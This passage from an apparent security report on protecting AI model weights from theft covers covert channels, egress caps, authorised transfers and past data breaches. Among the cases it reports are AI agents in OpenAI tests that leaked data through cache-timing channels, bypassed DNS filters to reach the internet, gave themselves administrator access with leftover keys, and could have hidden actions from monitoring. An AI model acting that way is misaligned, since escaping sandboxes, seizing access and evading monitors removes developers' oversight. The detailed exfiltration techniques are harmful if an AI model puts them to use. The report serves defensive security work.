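Cryptographic proofs that a server ran the model correctly would make a replay unnecessary, but they are much too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a thousand-token answer would take about a month.

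The check also finds ordinary faults, so developers have a reason to run it even when they don't suspect a theft. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks.

### Speculative decoding

Many services speed up inference with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. If it accepts them all, it may add one of its own. Each outcome uses the random numbers differently, so a verifier has to know which outcome produced each token. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the server record this and that the verifier run both models, but an intruder could falsify this record too. Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues included speculative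 decoding in their experiments.

Some versions also accept a draft token that is likely enough, which gives the thief more tokens to choose from. *DIVERSED* (Wang, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) goes further and blends the two models' probabilities in proportions that depend on the task and the text. It is faster because it doesn't require the output to match the large model's probabilities exactly. A verifier would also have to reproduce the blend.

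Keeping the random numbers in step is easier. Rinberg and colleagues point out that some software skips the draw when only one token remains possible, which shifts every later draw. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) avoids this by calculating each random number directly from the request's seed and the token's position. Different processors can then recreate the same draws without storing or exchanging them. The method is meant to increase speed, but a verification server could also use it.

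## Covert channels and other uncounted routes

Replaying a model's answers can expose data hidden in them, but a thief may not need the answers. A data centre also sends out name lookups, time requests, fault reports and maintenance traffic, and its machines give off radio waves, sound and light. Some of these routes bypass the device that counts outgoing bytes, and others pass through it without changing the count.

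### Slow channels and large files

In the 1980s, the US Defense Department published criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Under its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a channel that can carry more than 100 bits per second counts as high bandwidth, and one below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. A secure system should also be able to log the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

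The Department chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. The threshold therefore doesn't depend on how much data a thief needs, which makes an enormous difference:

| What the thief wants | At 1 bit/s | At 100 bit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key (256 bits) | 4 minutes | 3 seconds | under a second |
| One page describing a technique (3 kB) | 7 hours | 4 minutes | under a second |
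| 30,000 lines of code (1.2 MB) | 111 days | 27 hours | 10 seconds |
| LoRA adapter (100 MB) | 25 years | 93 days | 13 minutes |
| Weights compressed to 100 GB | 25,000 years | 250 years | 9 days |
| Uncompressed weights (1 TB) | 250,000 years | 2,500 years | 93 days |

However, the thresholds apply to a single channel, and a large site could have thousands. If 10,000 servers each leaked 100 bits per second, the total would be 1 megabit per second, enough to copy out the compressed weights in nine days. Even at 1 bit per second each, they would finish in two and a half years.

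The guideline divides covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, one program writes data where another can read it, such as in a spare field of a message. In a timing channel, one program changes how it uses shared equipment, and another detects the effect on its own speed. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes such channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs may not remove them. The thief may need a hidden program at each end, or only at the sending end if the signal is easy to interpret. The US government later supplemented the criteria with the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, which recommends good practices to manufacturers and evaluators.

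OpenAI found a timing channel in 2026 when it had teams of AI agents attack its defences. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the agents exchanged information between isolated environments through differences in the timing of a processor's cache, its small, fast memory. They had no network connection or shared files to write to. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) adds that researchers had given the agents code and hints to guide the tests. Such a channel only moves data between programs on the same hardware, so stolen weights would still have to cross the site border. But it could pass a key to a program that is allowed to communicate with the outside.

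### The routes compared

The table applies to the example site with 10,000 servers and one terabyte of output a day. The rates are illustrations, not measurements.

| Route | Example rate | Time for 1 TB | What the thief needs | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookups | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | Servers that can have outside names looked up | Many long or unfamiliar names |
| Time requests | 64 kbit/s | 4 years | Control of all the servers and an outside receiver | Requests to unapproved clocks |
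| Tunnel through a permitted service | 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | An outside service that accepts uploads | Volume, destination and duration |
| Packet headers | 124 kbit/s | 2 years | Control of header fields and an observer outside | Unusual values in those fields |
| Packet timing | 7.8 kbit/s | 33 years | Control of when packets leave and an observer outside | Unusual delays |
| Management network | 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | An administrator's access | Traffic records and cable inspections |
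| Stray radio, sound or light | 1 kbit/s | 250 years | A program inside and a receiver nearby | Surveys with radio or sound detectors |
| Portable storage | 2.2 Gbit/s | 1 hour | A person with access to readable weights | Device logs and searches |

The figure for portable storage assumes that somebody carries out a full one-terabyte device in an hour, after copying the data.

### Service traffic and tunnels

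Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address. A server without internet access can often still send a name to an internal machine called a resolver, which may pass it on to name servers outside the network. A sender can encode data in the name.

A full domain name can take up at most 255 bytes. If 100 of these held stolen data, sending one terabyte would require 10 billion DNS lookups. To finish in 93 days, the thief would have to make about 1,250 lookups per second, or one every eight seconds from each of the 10,000 servers. Defenders might not notice the lookups from one server, but they should notice the total for the site, because inference servers rarely need to look up new outside names.

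Filters meant to block only suspicious name lookups can fail. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's lookup filtering and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

A resolver that accepts only approved names is much safer. A thief could still send a signal by choosing which name to look up, but a list of 1,024 names allows only log₂(1,024) = 10 bits per lookup. At 1,250 lookups per second, sending one terabyte would take about 20 years. The developer can close this channel too by having the resolver refresh every approved address on a fixed schedule and answer the servers from its stored copy. The servers' lookups then have no effect on what leaves the site. OpenAI has since restricted lookups in the affected environment to a limited list. It also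 added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access.

Servers also get the correct time from other machines. If each of the 10,000 servers sent one 48-byte request a minute, and the thief could use every bit of it, sending one terabyte would take four years. A developer can close this route by keeping its own clock on site. Diagnostic messages, which test whether a machine can be reached, could be faster because each can carry more than a kilobyte. The developer can block them at the border, since engineers can run most such tests inside the network.

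Tunnelling means wrapping one kind of traffic inside another that the network permits. A thief might send data to an approved website that passes it on, and a filter that checks only the destination would accept the connection. Detectors can instead use traffic records, as in the I2P tests described earlier.

The site cap still applies to a tunnel if the cap counts traffic on every protocol. In the running example, the thief would have half a terabyte of spare capacity a day, however many protocols the tunnel used. The 22 hours in the table are possible only if the permitted service is exempt from the cap and has a 100-megabit link.

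The simplest defence is to block all outbound traffic by default and approve each exception. After the Hugging Face incident, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) passed on similar advice from experts and service providers to list approved addresses and allow only necessary outbound connections. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI redrew its network boundaries so that compromising a single workload isn't enough to reach the internet or internal networks.

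A ban on internet access usually leaves some connections open. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet, but according to Exame, the infrastructure keeps the connections it needs to operate. Any of these can be used to tunnel data out, so the egress cap should cover them all.

The monitoring also has to work when the software it watches is hostile. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A separate device that counts bytes on the cable would still count the traffic from hidden actions.

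### Packet headers and timing

Every packet begins with a header that contains addresses and other control data. If a thief can choose the value of a 16-bit header field without disrupting delivery, each packet can carry two stolen bytes. The example site's terabyte of daily output fills about 670 million large packets, so the headers could leak 1.3 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a thief could copy out weights compressed to 100 gigabytes in 75 days.

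Small packets make this much worse. If the site sends a packet for every ten tokens so that customers can watch their answers appear, it sends 50 billion packets a day. Two bytes hidden in each header would leak 100 gigabytes a day, which is a full copy of the compressed weights. A timing channel that conveyed one bit per packet would take 16 days to leak as much. Greenblatt's suggestion of combining 128 customers' answers in each message would reduce both leaks 128-fold, to about 0.8 gigabytes and 49 megabytes a day. A busy site can therefore send enough packets to make some classical covert channels dangerous.

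A thief can send data out by changing bits that would have left anyway, or by changing when they leave. Counting every bit on the physical link doesn't expose either method, because the total stays the same. Rebuilding the headers, one of the techniques in the NIST guidance, closes a header channel only if the thief doesn't control the gateway that rebuilds them.

The gateway can hide timing by sending one message of fixed size at fixed intervals and filling unused space with padding. At ten messages per second, an answer waits an average of 50 milliseconds for the next message. The link also has to run at its busiest rate all day, which at the example site might mean sending 1.5 terabytes instead of one. The developer should count the data before the gateway adds padding, because a counter after that point would show the same total whether or not a theft was under way.

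An accomplice with a customer account could still learn something from how long an answer took. If each of the site's 500 million daily answers revealed one bit this way, 63 megabytes would leak per day, and extracting the compressed weights would take more than four years. The thief would need accomplices to receive all those answers, which is hardly realistic.

### Management networks and equipment links

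Many servers contain a small second computer that lets administrators restart or repair the machine when its main software has failed. This second computer often has its own network port and a separate management network. A gigabit management connection could carry one terabyte in 2.2 hours, or the compressed weights in 13 minutes. Cooling and power equipment may also have a mobile connection that sends fault reports to the manufacturer. A mobile connection running at 10 megabits per second would carry the compressed weights in less than a day.

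These are ordinary links that the people who set the cap may have overlooked. A thief still needs a path from the weights to the link, such as a server connected to both networks or an administrator's account. The developer can look for such paths by comparing its network plans with the actual cables and traffic records, and by surveying the building for mobile transmitters.

A developer can send management traffic through the same border counter, but administrators then lose their backup route if the main border equipment fails. A separate backup link avoids this, and its physical speed can be low because commands to restart a machine need very little bandwidth.

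### Radio, sound and portable storage

A program can change a processor's radio emissions by varying its activity, or a fan's sound by varying its speed. A nearby receiver can turn these changes into bits. Noise, distance and walls keep the rate low. Even at 1,000 bits per second, which would be fast for sound, the compressed weights would take 25 years to send.

A hidden phone or wireless adapter is a much greater danger than stray emissions, because it is built to send data. At 10 megabits per second, it could send out the weights in less than a day. To prevent weight theft, a developer should therefore first remove radios and search for transmitters. Shielding the building to block weak stray emissions mainly protects smaller secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list isolated rooms with such shielding among the measures for protecting algorithmic insights at their two highest security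 levels.

Once filled, portable storage can be carried away faster than most networks could transfer the same data. A one-terabyte memory card can be smaller than a fingernail. Copying the full weights at 100 megabytes per second takes almost three hours, but copying the compressed version takes 17 minutes. The copying also requires a machine that lets the thief read the weights directly and connect the device.

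The developer can disable or block unused ports, record every new device, and raise an alarm when anyone reads a large part of the weights. These measures complement searches at the door, which may miss a small storage device. Failed drives may still hold weights, and destroying them on site avoids having to trust a repair company.

### Keys, passwords and algorithms

A thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights from a less secure site needs only a 256-bit key to unlock the entire model, so the size of the weights no longer protects them. At 1 bit per second, the key would leak in about four minutes, and no realistic egress budget would detect it. The developer can keep the key in a hardware module that uses it without revealing it, and should treat the encrypted backup as something it must protect too.

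Login credentials can also give an intruder more access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI test in which a model gave itself new administrator access using signing-key material that other agents had left on the system. If an administrator can raise the egress cap or turn off a filter, an intruder with a secret of a few hundred bits may be able to send out a terabyte.

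Short-lived credentials reduce this danger. If a random 256-bit credential expires after five minutes, a channel has to carry at least 0.85 bits per second to leak all of it in time. A channel at the guideline's logging threshold of 0.1 bits per second would leak only 30 bits. But expiry doesn't stop an intruder who uses the credential from inside the site.

Changing keys doesn't protect secret ideas, such as training techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable AI techniques lack the "size defense" that weights have. A complex training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, but it could still leak in days at 100 bits per second. A training method may also exist in code, in documents and in its developers' memories, so blocking one route leaves the others open.

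The 20 experts consulted rated spying through people, and exploiting weaknesses in staffing and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people and machines hold the complete secret. This disrupts daily work more than protecting weights does, because a developer can keep weights on central servers, but researchers have to discuss their ideas.

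Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen technique may improve several generations of models but takes computing power, data and engineers to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A strict egress cap therefore also protects some of these techniques, but only those that a thief can't learn more easily from an employee.

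## Authorised transfers of whole models

A developer also has to send complete copies of the weights out of a site. The example site has half a terabyte a day to spare under the ordinary cap, so a five-terabyte model would take ten days to send. A separate 100-gigabit link could carry it in less than seven minutes. Developers therefore need a faster path that is exempt from the cap, and a thief who gains control of that path doesn't have to compress the weights, hide them or wait.

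### Where the weights have to go

A developer that trains a model in one place and runs it in others has to send the finished weights to every data centre that will serve the model, including those in regions it expands into later. It has to send them again for each new version. Cloud companies that sell access to the model also need copies, and the developer keeps backups. Some outside evaluators want the weights so they can study or retrain the model itself, and some customers have to run the model on their own machines because their networks have no internet connection.

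Only the sender needs an exemption from its egress cap. Serving sites have to receive weights but never have to pass them on, so every copy can come from one central store. With ten serving sites, this leaves ten routes to guard, compared with 90 one-way routes if the sites can all send copies to one another. Only the store needs fast egress. The serving sites can receive the weights through an inward data diode and keep their egress slow. The drawback is that the central store becomes the most valuable target.

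Backups are the hardest transfers to supervise. Software may save the state of a training run every few hours, too often for anyone to approve each copy by hand. The developer can give standing approval for one kind of file to go to one destination, but a thief who changes that destination receives every new version automatically. Restoring a backup is much rarer, so it can go through a full approval procedure.

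### A transfer from request to receipt

Suppose a training site sends a one-terabyte model to a new serving site over a 10-gigabit link, which takes about 13 minutes. An engineer first files a request that names the model, the destination and the reason. If the company makes dozens of transfers a month, a false request may look like all the others. Somebody should therefore check each request against a deployment plan that the engineer can't edit.

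Two people then approve the request. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for enforcing this rule technically, for example by splitting a secret between the approvers so that neither can act alone. For operations on weights, at least one approver must hold the highest of the draft's five staff clearances.

Two approvals give much less protection if the thief can choose who gives them. Suppose 20 employees can approve transfers, and a foreign intelligence service has an independent 5% chance of recruiting each one. The chance that it recruits at least two is 26%. If the system assigns two approvers at random, the chance that the service has recruited both is 0.25%. The thief could still cancel and resubmit the request until the system assigned two recruited approvers, so the system should also limit and log repeated requests.

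The approvers sign a list of each file's name, size and hash, and the destination. The transfer machine blocks anything else. The list can also catch mistakes. Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code Leak* (2026). At 40 bytes a line, that is about 20 megabytes, far too little to stand out in a one-terabyte transfer. A list of permitted files could have stopped the release, but only if somebody had compiled it separately, because a list written by the packaging program would contain the same error.

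The list that approvers sign should identify the destination by a cryptographic key, because an intruder can redirect traffic meant for a network address. The draft standard calls for AI processors to prove their identity and configuration before anyone sends them sensitive data. These checks don't help if a compromised computer alters the list before the approvers sign it, since nobody can recognise a model from its hash. The approvers therefore need a separate device that displays what they are signing.

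The sender encrypts the files, and a different team holds the key until the destination has proved its identity. A thief who intercepts the transfer cannot use the files without the key. This protection fails if one administrator can access both the files and the key. Each transfer also needs its own key. Otherwise, if a recipient leaks the key, a thief can decrypt every copy they have intercepted.

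A system used to transfer model weights shouldn't hold the key that decrypts them. The thefts from MOVEit Transfer, a product that organisations use to exchange large files, illustrate why. In May 2023, the criminal group Cl0p began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the product and stole files belonging to more than 2,000 organisations. The group didn't have to break into each organisation's internal network, because the files were on servers that outsiders could reach. The stolen copies would have been of little use if the senders had encrypted the files with keys that those servers never held. A developer should also delete files from a transfer server as soon as the recipient has them.

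The fast path opens only for the transfer. A time limit alone is a loose control, because a 10-gigabit link left open for 20 minutes can carry 1.5 terabytes, enough for the approved model and five copies compressed to 100 gigabytes each. The device that controls the path should therefore also close it after a set number of bytes and allow traffic only to the approved destination. It must close the path automatically, so that nobody has to remember to.

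When the files arrive, the recipient recalculates their hashes, compares them with the signed list and returns a signed receipt. Matching hashes prove that the right files arrived intact, but not that nobody made another copy along the way, so the recipient also has to account for temporary files and failed transfers.

After the transfer, the developer compares the number of bytes approved with the number that an independent counter recorded leaving the site. The two never match exactly. If each 1,500-byte packet contains 40 bytes of addressing and control data, a one-terabyte file produces about 27 gigabytes of overhead, more than a quarter of the size of a compressed copy of the model. The developer can calculate this overhead in advance, but can't predict how many lost packets will need resending. Interruptions can create a larger discrepancy. If a transfer stops at 90% and restarts from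 the beginning, 1.9 terabytes leave the site, and a thief could cause the interruption to explain the extra traffic. Software that resumes a transfer where it stopped avoids most of this discrepancy, and resending any more than that should require a new approval.

### Moving weights by courier

The draft SL5 standard requires each weight enclave (an isolated area that holds model weights) to fit inside a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer above an enclave's outbound bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

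There is a reported precedent for delivering model weights by hand. OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for researchers from three US national laboratories. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative had brought the weights to the laboratory in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security officers.

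A courier who delivers five terabytes in 12 hours matches a network connection averaging 926 megabits per second. The developer also has a physical object to guard during the journey, though a thief who steals it gets only encrypted data if the key travels separately. The thief could keep that data for years, so the developer has to protect the key long after the delivery.

Loading the media may be the most dangerous step, because a machine has to read the complete weights and write them to a portable device, which a developer would normally prevent. The draft requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times in the secured areas that contain these systems. The developer could also reserve one machine for the task.

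The draft requires at least two network encryptors in series, from different manufacturers, on each link between facilities in the wider SL5 network, such as an office and a data centre. This rule doesn't permit a connection between two enclaves. The draft also requires enclave traffic that leaves the secured area to run through a protected line, with hardened conduit and alarms, even when it is encrypted.

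Encryptors stop an outsider from reading the traffic, but they don't stop an intruder at one end from sending stolen files to an accomplice at the other. They also make the link less reliable, because if they block all traffic when they fail, a fault in either one cuts the connection. The draft lists finding suitable backup arrangements among its unsolved problems.

The courier rule would most hinder developers who train one model across several sites. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and an uncompressed update for a trillion-parameter model can be two terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues say the sites might exchange updates on physical media once a day, but call this idea speculative. They acknowledge that the rule might make such training infeasible. They also ask whether any long-distance link can be secure enough against the most capable states, even with several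 encryptors, and invite evidence that could change the requirement.

### Approved recipients who leak

Even when a transfer goes as planned, someone else then has the weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's list of ways to attack an AI developer, which includes "organizationally approved access" and vendors with access to information. Two well-known language models leaked through such access.

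In February 2023, Meta released a family of models called LLaMA to researchers, saying it would approve them case by case. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone then posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Fortune (2023) quotes Vice as saying this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, which come to about 236 gigabytes in total at 16 bits per parameter. Anyone with a gigabit connection could pass on the whole set in about half an hour.

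An egress cap at Meta would have made no difference, because Meta intended to send the weights out and the recipients had their own connections. More recipients make a leak much more likely. If each of 100 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal questioned whether Meta had seriously tried to prevent the leak. In a June 2023 letter, published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they called the release "unrestrained and permissive" and asked how many researchers had received the weights and under what safeguards. Meta told CyberScoop that its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

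The second leak involved the French company Mistral. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, later said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The copy was quantized and watermarked. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had helped to identify the source. The watermark didn't stop the model from spreading, and when VentureBeat published its article, the files were still online and somebody had already produced an unquantized version.

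The LLaMA and Mistral cases both show that one person with legitimate access can be enough to cause a leak. Neither shows how well a developer can protect its most valuable model at a customer's site. Meta wanted researchers to have LLaMA, and Mensch described the Mistral model as old and said the company had distributed it "quite openly". A developer would presumably choose fewer recipients for a frontier model and supervise them more closely.

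### Export through a cloud platform

A thief may also exploit a cloud platform's own functions for moving models. Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. The security company's researchers tested the flaws in their own project, and Google has since fixed both.

For the first, they ran a custom training job, a standard feature that lets customers run their own code. The platform gave the job an identity that could read and export data from all the project's storage, far more access than the job needed. For the second, they deployed a model that contained hostile code. The code gave them access to the service account that the platform used for running models. That account could only read data, but this was enough to copy every other model deployed in the project.

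The copied files included the adapters of fine-tuned language models. Google's control panel disabled the export button for these models, but the service account could read the storage that held the files. An adapter is small enough to be copied out without exceeding a cap meant for ordinary answers, so the developer has to rely on permissions to protect it.

Palo Alto Networks recommends that companies let very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones, keep testing separate from live services, and check every model before deploying it. Keeping valuable models in separate projects would limit how many a thief could reach through one flaw. If a developer's weights are on a partner's cloud, every function that copies, exports or backs up a model is a transfer path, and the partner has to apply the same approvals and byte counts to each one.

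### Avoiding the transfer

The safest option is for the developer not to transfer the weights at all. Hawley and Blumenthal asked Meta whether it had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through an API or a restricted environment on its own servers. That would suit many evaluators, who only need the model's answers. Those who have to examine the weights could work in an isolated room at the developer's site.

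A customer with a disconnected network has no such alternative and needs a copy on site. Anthropic points out in a paper on confidential inference that the computation needs full access to the weights, even when their owner wants to keep them secret from the other parties. Encrypting the weights in transit therefore isn't enough. The draft SL5 standard calls for processors that decrypt the weights internally and prevent the rest of the computer from reading them. According to the draft, current products fall short. The memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, depends on a separate central processor. Manufacturers' security claims also exclude physical attacks, which a customer who owns the machine has plenty of time to attempt.

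## What past bulk data thefts show

Most of the copying times given so far come from calculations. Investigations of two large thefts of other kinds of data, from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 2016 and the credit agency Equifax in 2017, show how long the thieves had in practice and why nobody stopped them.

| | Equifax | CIA ("Vault 7") |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen data | Personal details of about 145 million Americans | Hacking tools and internal documents |
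| Volume | Roughly 15 to 30 GB (estimate) | 180 GB to 34 TB |
| Duration | About 76 days | Unknown, during spring 2016 |
| Average rate | 18 to 35 kbit/s | 0.2 to 34 Mbit/s if spread over three months |
| Route | Encrypted web traffic | Probably portable storage |
| Discovery | A network administrator renewed an expired certificate | WikiLeaks announced that it had the files |
| Time from start to discovery | About 11 weeks | About a year |

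The Equifax volume is based on an assumed 100 to 200 bytes for each person's name, address, birth date and social security number. The thieves took other files too, so the true total may be higher. The range for the CIA theft is the agency's own estimate, but the rates depend on how long the copying took. An employee writing to a drive at 100 megabytes per second could have copied 180 gigabytes in half an hour and 34 terabytes in four days.

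None of the average rates is high. Even 34 megabits per second is only slightly more than a third of the average rate at which the example site sends its customers one terabyte a day.

### Equifax and the expired certificate

*Data Protection*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, reconstructs the Equifax theft largely from what the company told the agency's investigators. On March 10, 2017, two days after a public warning about a flaw in widely used web software, somebody scanned Equifax's systems and found a server that still had the flaw. The server ran a portal where people could dispute errors in their credit records. On May 13, attackers used the flaw to get in.

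The portal needed only three databases. While searching them, the attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords that gave them access to 48 more. They ran about 9,000 queries in all, 265 of which returned personal data, according to the House Oversight Committee majority staff's report *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018).

The US government later charged four members of China's military with the theft. The indictment, *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong* (2020), alleges that they compressed the results, divided large files into smaller ones and downloaded them with ordinary web commands. In one case they packed 49 directories into an archive, split it into 600-megabyte pieces and sent these to a server in the Netherlands. They used about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries, which made the traffic harder to trace to one source, and deleted the archives afterwards.

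The same method would work for weights. A model compressed to 100 gigabytes fills 167 pieces of 600 megabytes, so a thief who sent a little over two pieces a day, or 1.3 gigabytes, would finish within 76 days. That daily amount is about 0.13% of the example site's text. An uncompressed one-terabyte model would need 22 pieces a day to finish in the same time.

Equifax had a device to inspect outgoing traffic for signs of an attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate to read encrypted traffic, but Equifax had let the certificate expire, so encrypted traffic passed through uninspected. GAO puts the expiry about 10 months before the breach, which would be around July 2016. The House committee found that the device had been inactive for 19 months, which points to the beginning of 2016. On either date, Equifax couldn't read the encrypted traffic during the theft until the day it discovered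 the attack.

On July 29, an administrator making routine checks replaced the certificate. Inspection resumed, and the administrator noticed commands that weren't part of normal operations. Equifax blocked the addresses they came from and took the portal offline the next day. The device could evidently have detected the attack much earlier if it had been working.

Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring important domains, according to the committee's announcement, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018).

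The device failed open, so traffic continued to flow when inspection stopped. If it had failed closed, the portal would have stopped working when the certificate expired, and somebody would presumably have renewed it within hours. A developer who inspects a model's answers for hidden weights faces the same choice, and failing open is tempting because customers notice an outage at once but don't notice missing inspection. A simple safeguard is to send a harmless test file through the device every day and check that it raises an alarm.

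A device that only counts bytes would still work with an expired certificate, but it would have done little to help Equifax. The estimated volume of stolen data averages 190 to 380 megabytes a day, which could easily go unnoticed in a large company's legitimate traffic. Catching the theft of personal records therefore depended on inspecting the traffic's contents.

### Vault 7 and the missing records

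On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The agency set up a task force to investigate. A redacted excerpt of the task force's findings is public because prosecutors used it as evidence in a court case and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained it from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

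The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (October 2017) concludes that an employee stole the data in spring 2016. It estimates the volume as "at least 180 gigabytes to as much as 34 terabytes", equivalent to 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages of text. The upper figure is nearly 190 times the lower one. The task force wrote that it could not determine the precise scope and was relying on educated assumptions.

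The files came from a network on which the agency's hackers developed their tools. The agency didn't monitor what individual users did there or keep a robust record of activity on the network's servers. Users shared administrators' passwords and could reach old data indefinitely. The agency hadn't divided most of the sensitive tools into separate compartments, and it had no effective controls on removable media such as portable drives.

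However, the network had passed the agency's certification and met all its requirements at the time. The CIA monitored its main office network more closely but let the teams that ran operational systems largely police themselves, because they needed speed and unusual functions. AI developers may face similar pressure from researchers who want unrestricted tools. These researchers have good reasons to ask for exemptions, but the machines they use may hold the newest weights.

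The agency also missed warning signs about a person with access to its secrets, or failed to act on them in a coordinated way. An egress cap would not have made up for either failure. The absence of controls suggests that the employee carried the data out on a drive, in which case none of it had to cross the network border.

A developer with an estimate as wide as the CIA's would not know whether it had lost nothing usable or every model it owned. The lower figure is less than a fifth of the size of an uncompressed one-terabyte model, but nearly twice the size of a copy compressed to 100 gigabytes.

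An independent counter can narrow this range even when it fails to stop a theft. Suppose a site's ordinary output over a month should have been 30 terabytes, and the counter recorded 30.05. If the thief added to the normal traffic without replacing any of it, at most 50 gigabytes were stolen through that exit. The estimate depends on how accurately the developer knows the site's normal traffic, and it leaves out anything someone carried out on a drive.

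Equifax had better evidence after its theft. The attackers tried to cover their tracks but left the logs on its systems undamaged, so investigators could reconstruct the individual commands. Even so, the company first announced 143 million victims and later raised the number to 148 million.

### The folder that was probably too large

According to the CIA report, the development network also held the "Gold" folder, which contained the final versions of all the tools and their source code. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, a finding that bears directly on whether size protects data.

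It gave three reasons. The folder was better protected than the rest. WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools from another part of the network, even though the Gold folder held newer versions that were easier to use. And the folder's size, "several terabytes", made it harder to export.

This supports the idea behind egress limits, but only weakly. The employee's most valuable target, a folder about as large as a frontier model, was apparently not taken, while smaller collections leaked. But the task force couldn't separate the effect of size from that of better protection, and it was judging what WikiLeaks possessed, not observing what the employee copied. Its upper estimate of the amount stolen, 34 terabytes, is more than large enough to include the folder. Size alone would also have been a modest obstacle to someone with a drive, because copying three terabytes at 100 megabytes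 per second takes just over eight hours.

### How long intruders have

Two cases can't show what is typical. Companies that investigate break-ins publish yearly statistics that cover many more incidents in much less detail. They usually measure dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and when the victim learns of the break-in.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases it handled in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs at the victim company. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access through network equipment, went undetected for an average of 393 days.

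Sophos (2026) examined 661 cases in 70 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) reports a median dwell time of only three days in these cases. Intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, which many organisations use to manage accounts and permissions.

Intruders can begin removing data almost as quickly. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 incidents, reports that "the fastest cases" took 72 minutes from first access to exfiltration, four times faster than a year earlier. According to the press release published in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), these cases were the fastest quarter of intrusions, and the earlier figure was 285 minutes.

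The previous year's report from Sophos (2025) gives a more typical figure. In cases of ransomware, data theft and extortion, the median time from the start of an attack to exfiltration was about 73 hours, and the median time from exfiltration to detection was 2.7 hours.

| Interval | Time | Caseload |
|---|---|---|
| First access to exfiltration, fastest quarter | 72 minutes | KBI.Media, on Palo Alto Networks' cases |
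| First access to Active Directory, median | 3.4 hours | Help Net Security, on Sophos's cases |
| Start of attack to exfiltration, median | 73 hours | Sophos, 2025 edition, three types of attack |
| Exfiltration to detection, median | 2.7 hours | Sophos, 2025 edition, three types of attack |
| Dwell time, median | 3 days | Help Net Security, on Sophos's cases |
| Dwell time, median | 14 days | Mandiant, all cases |
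| Dwell time for espionage, median | 122 days | Mandiant, espionage cases |
| Dwell time with BRICKSTORM, average | 393 days | Mandiant, BRICKSTORM cases |

The exfiltration times measure when data began to leave, not how long the copying took. Small files may finish copying almost as soon as they start, but weights behind a cap would still be copying long after the first byte leaves. A later calculation compares the dwell times with the time needed to finish.

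### Why the averages can mislead

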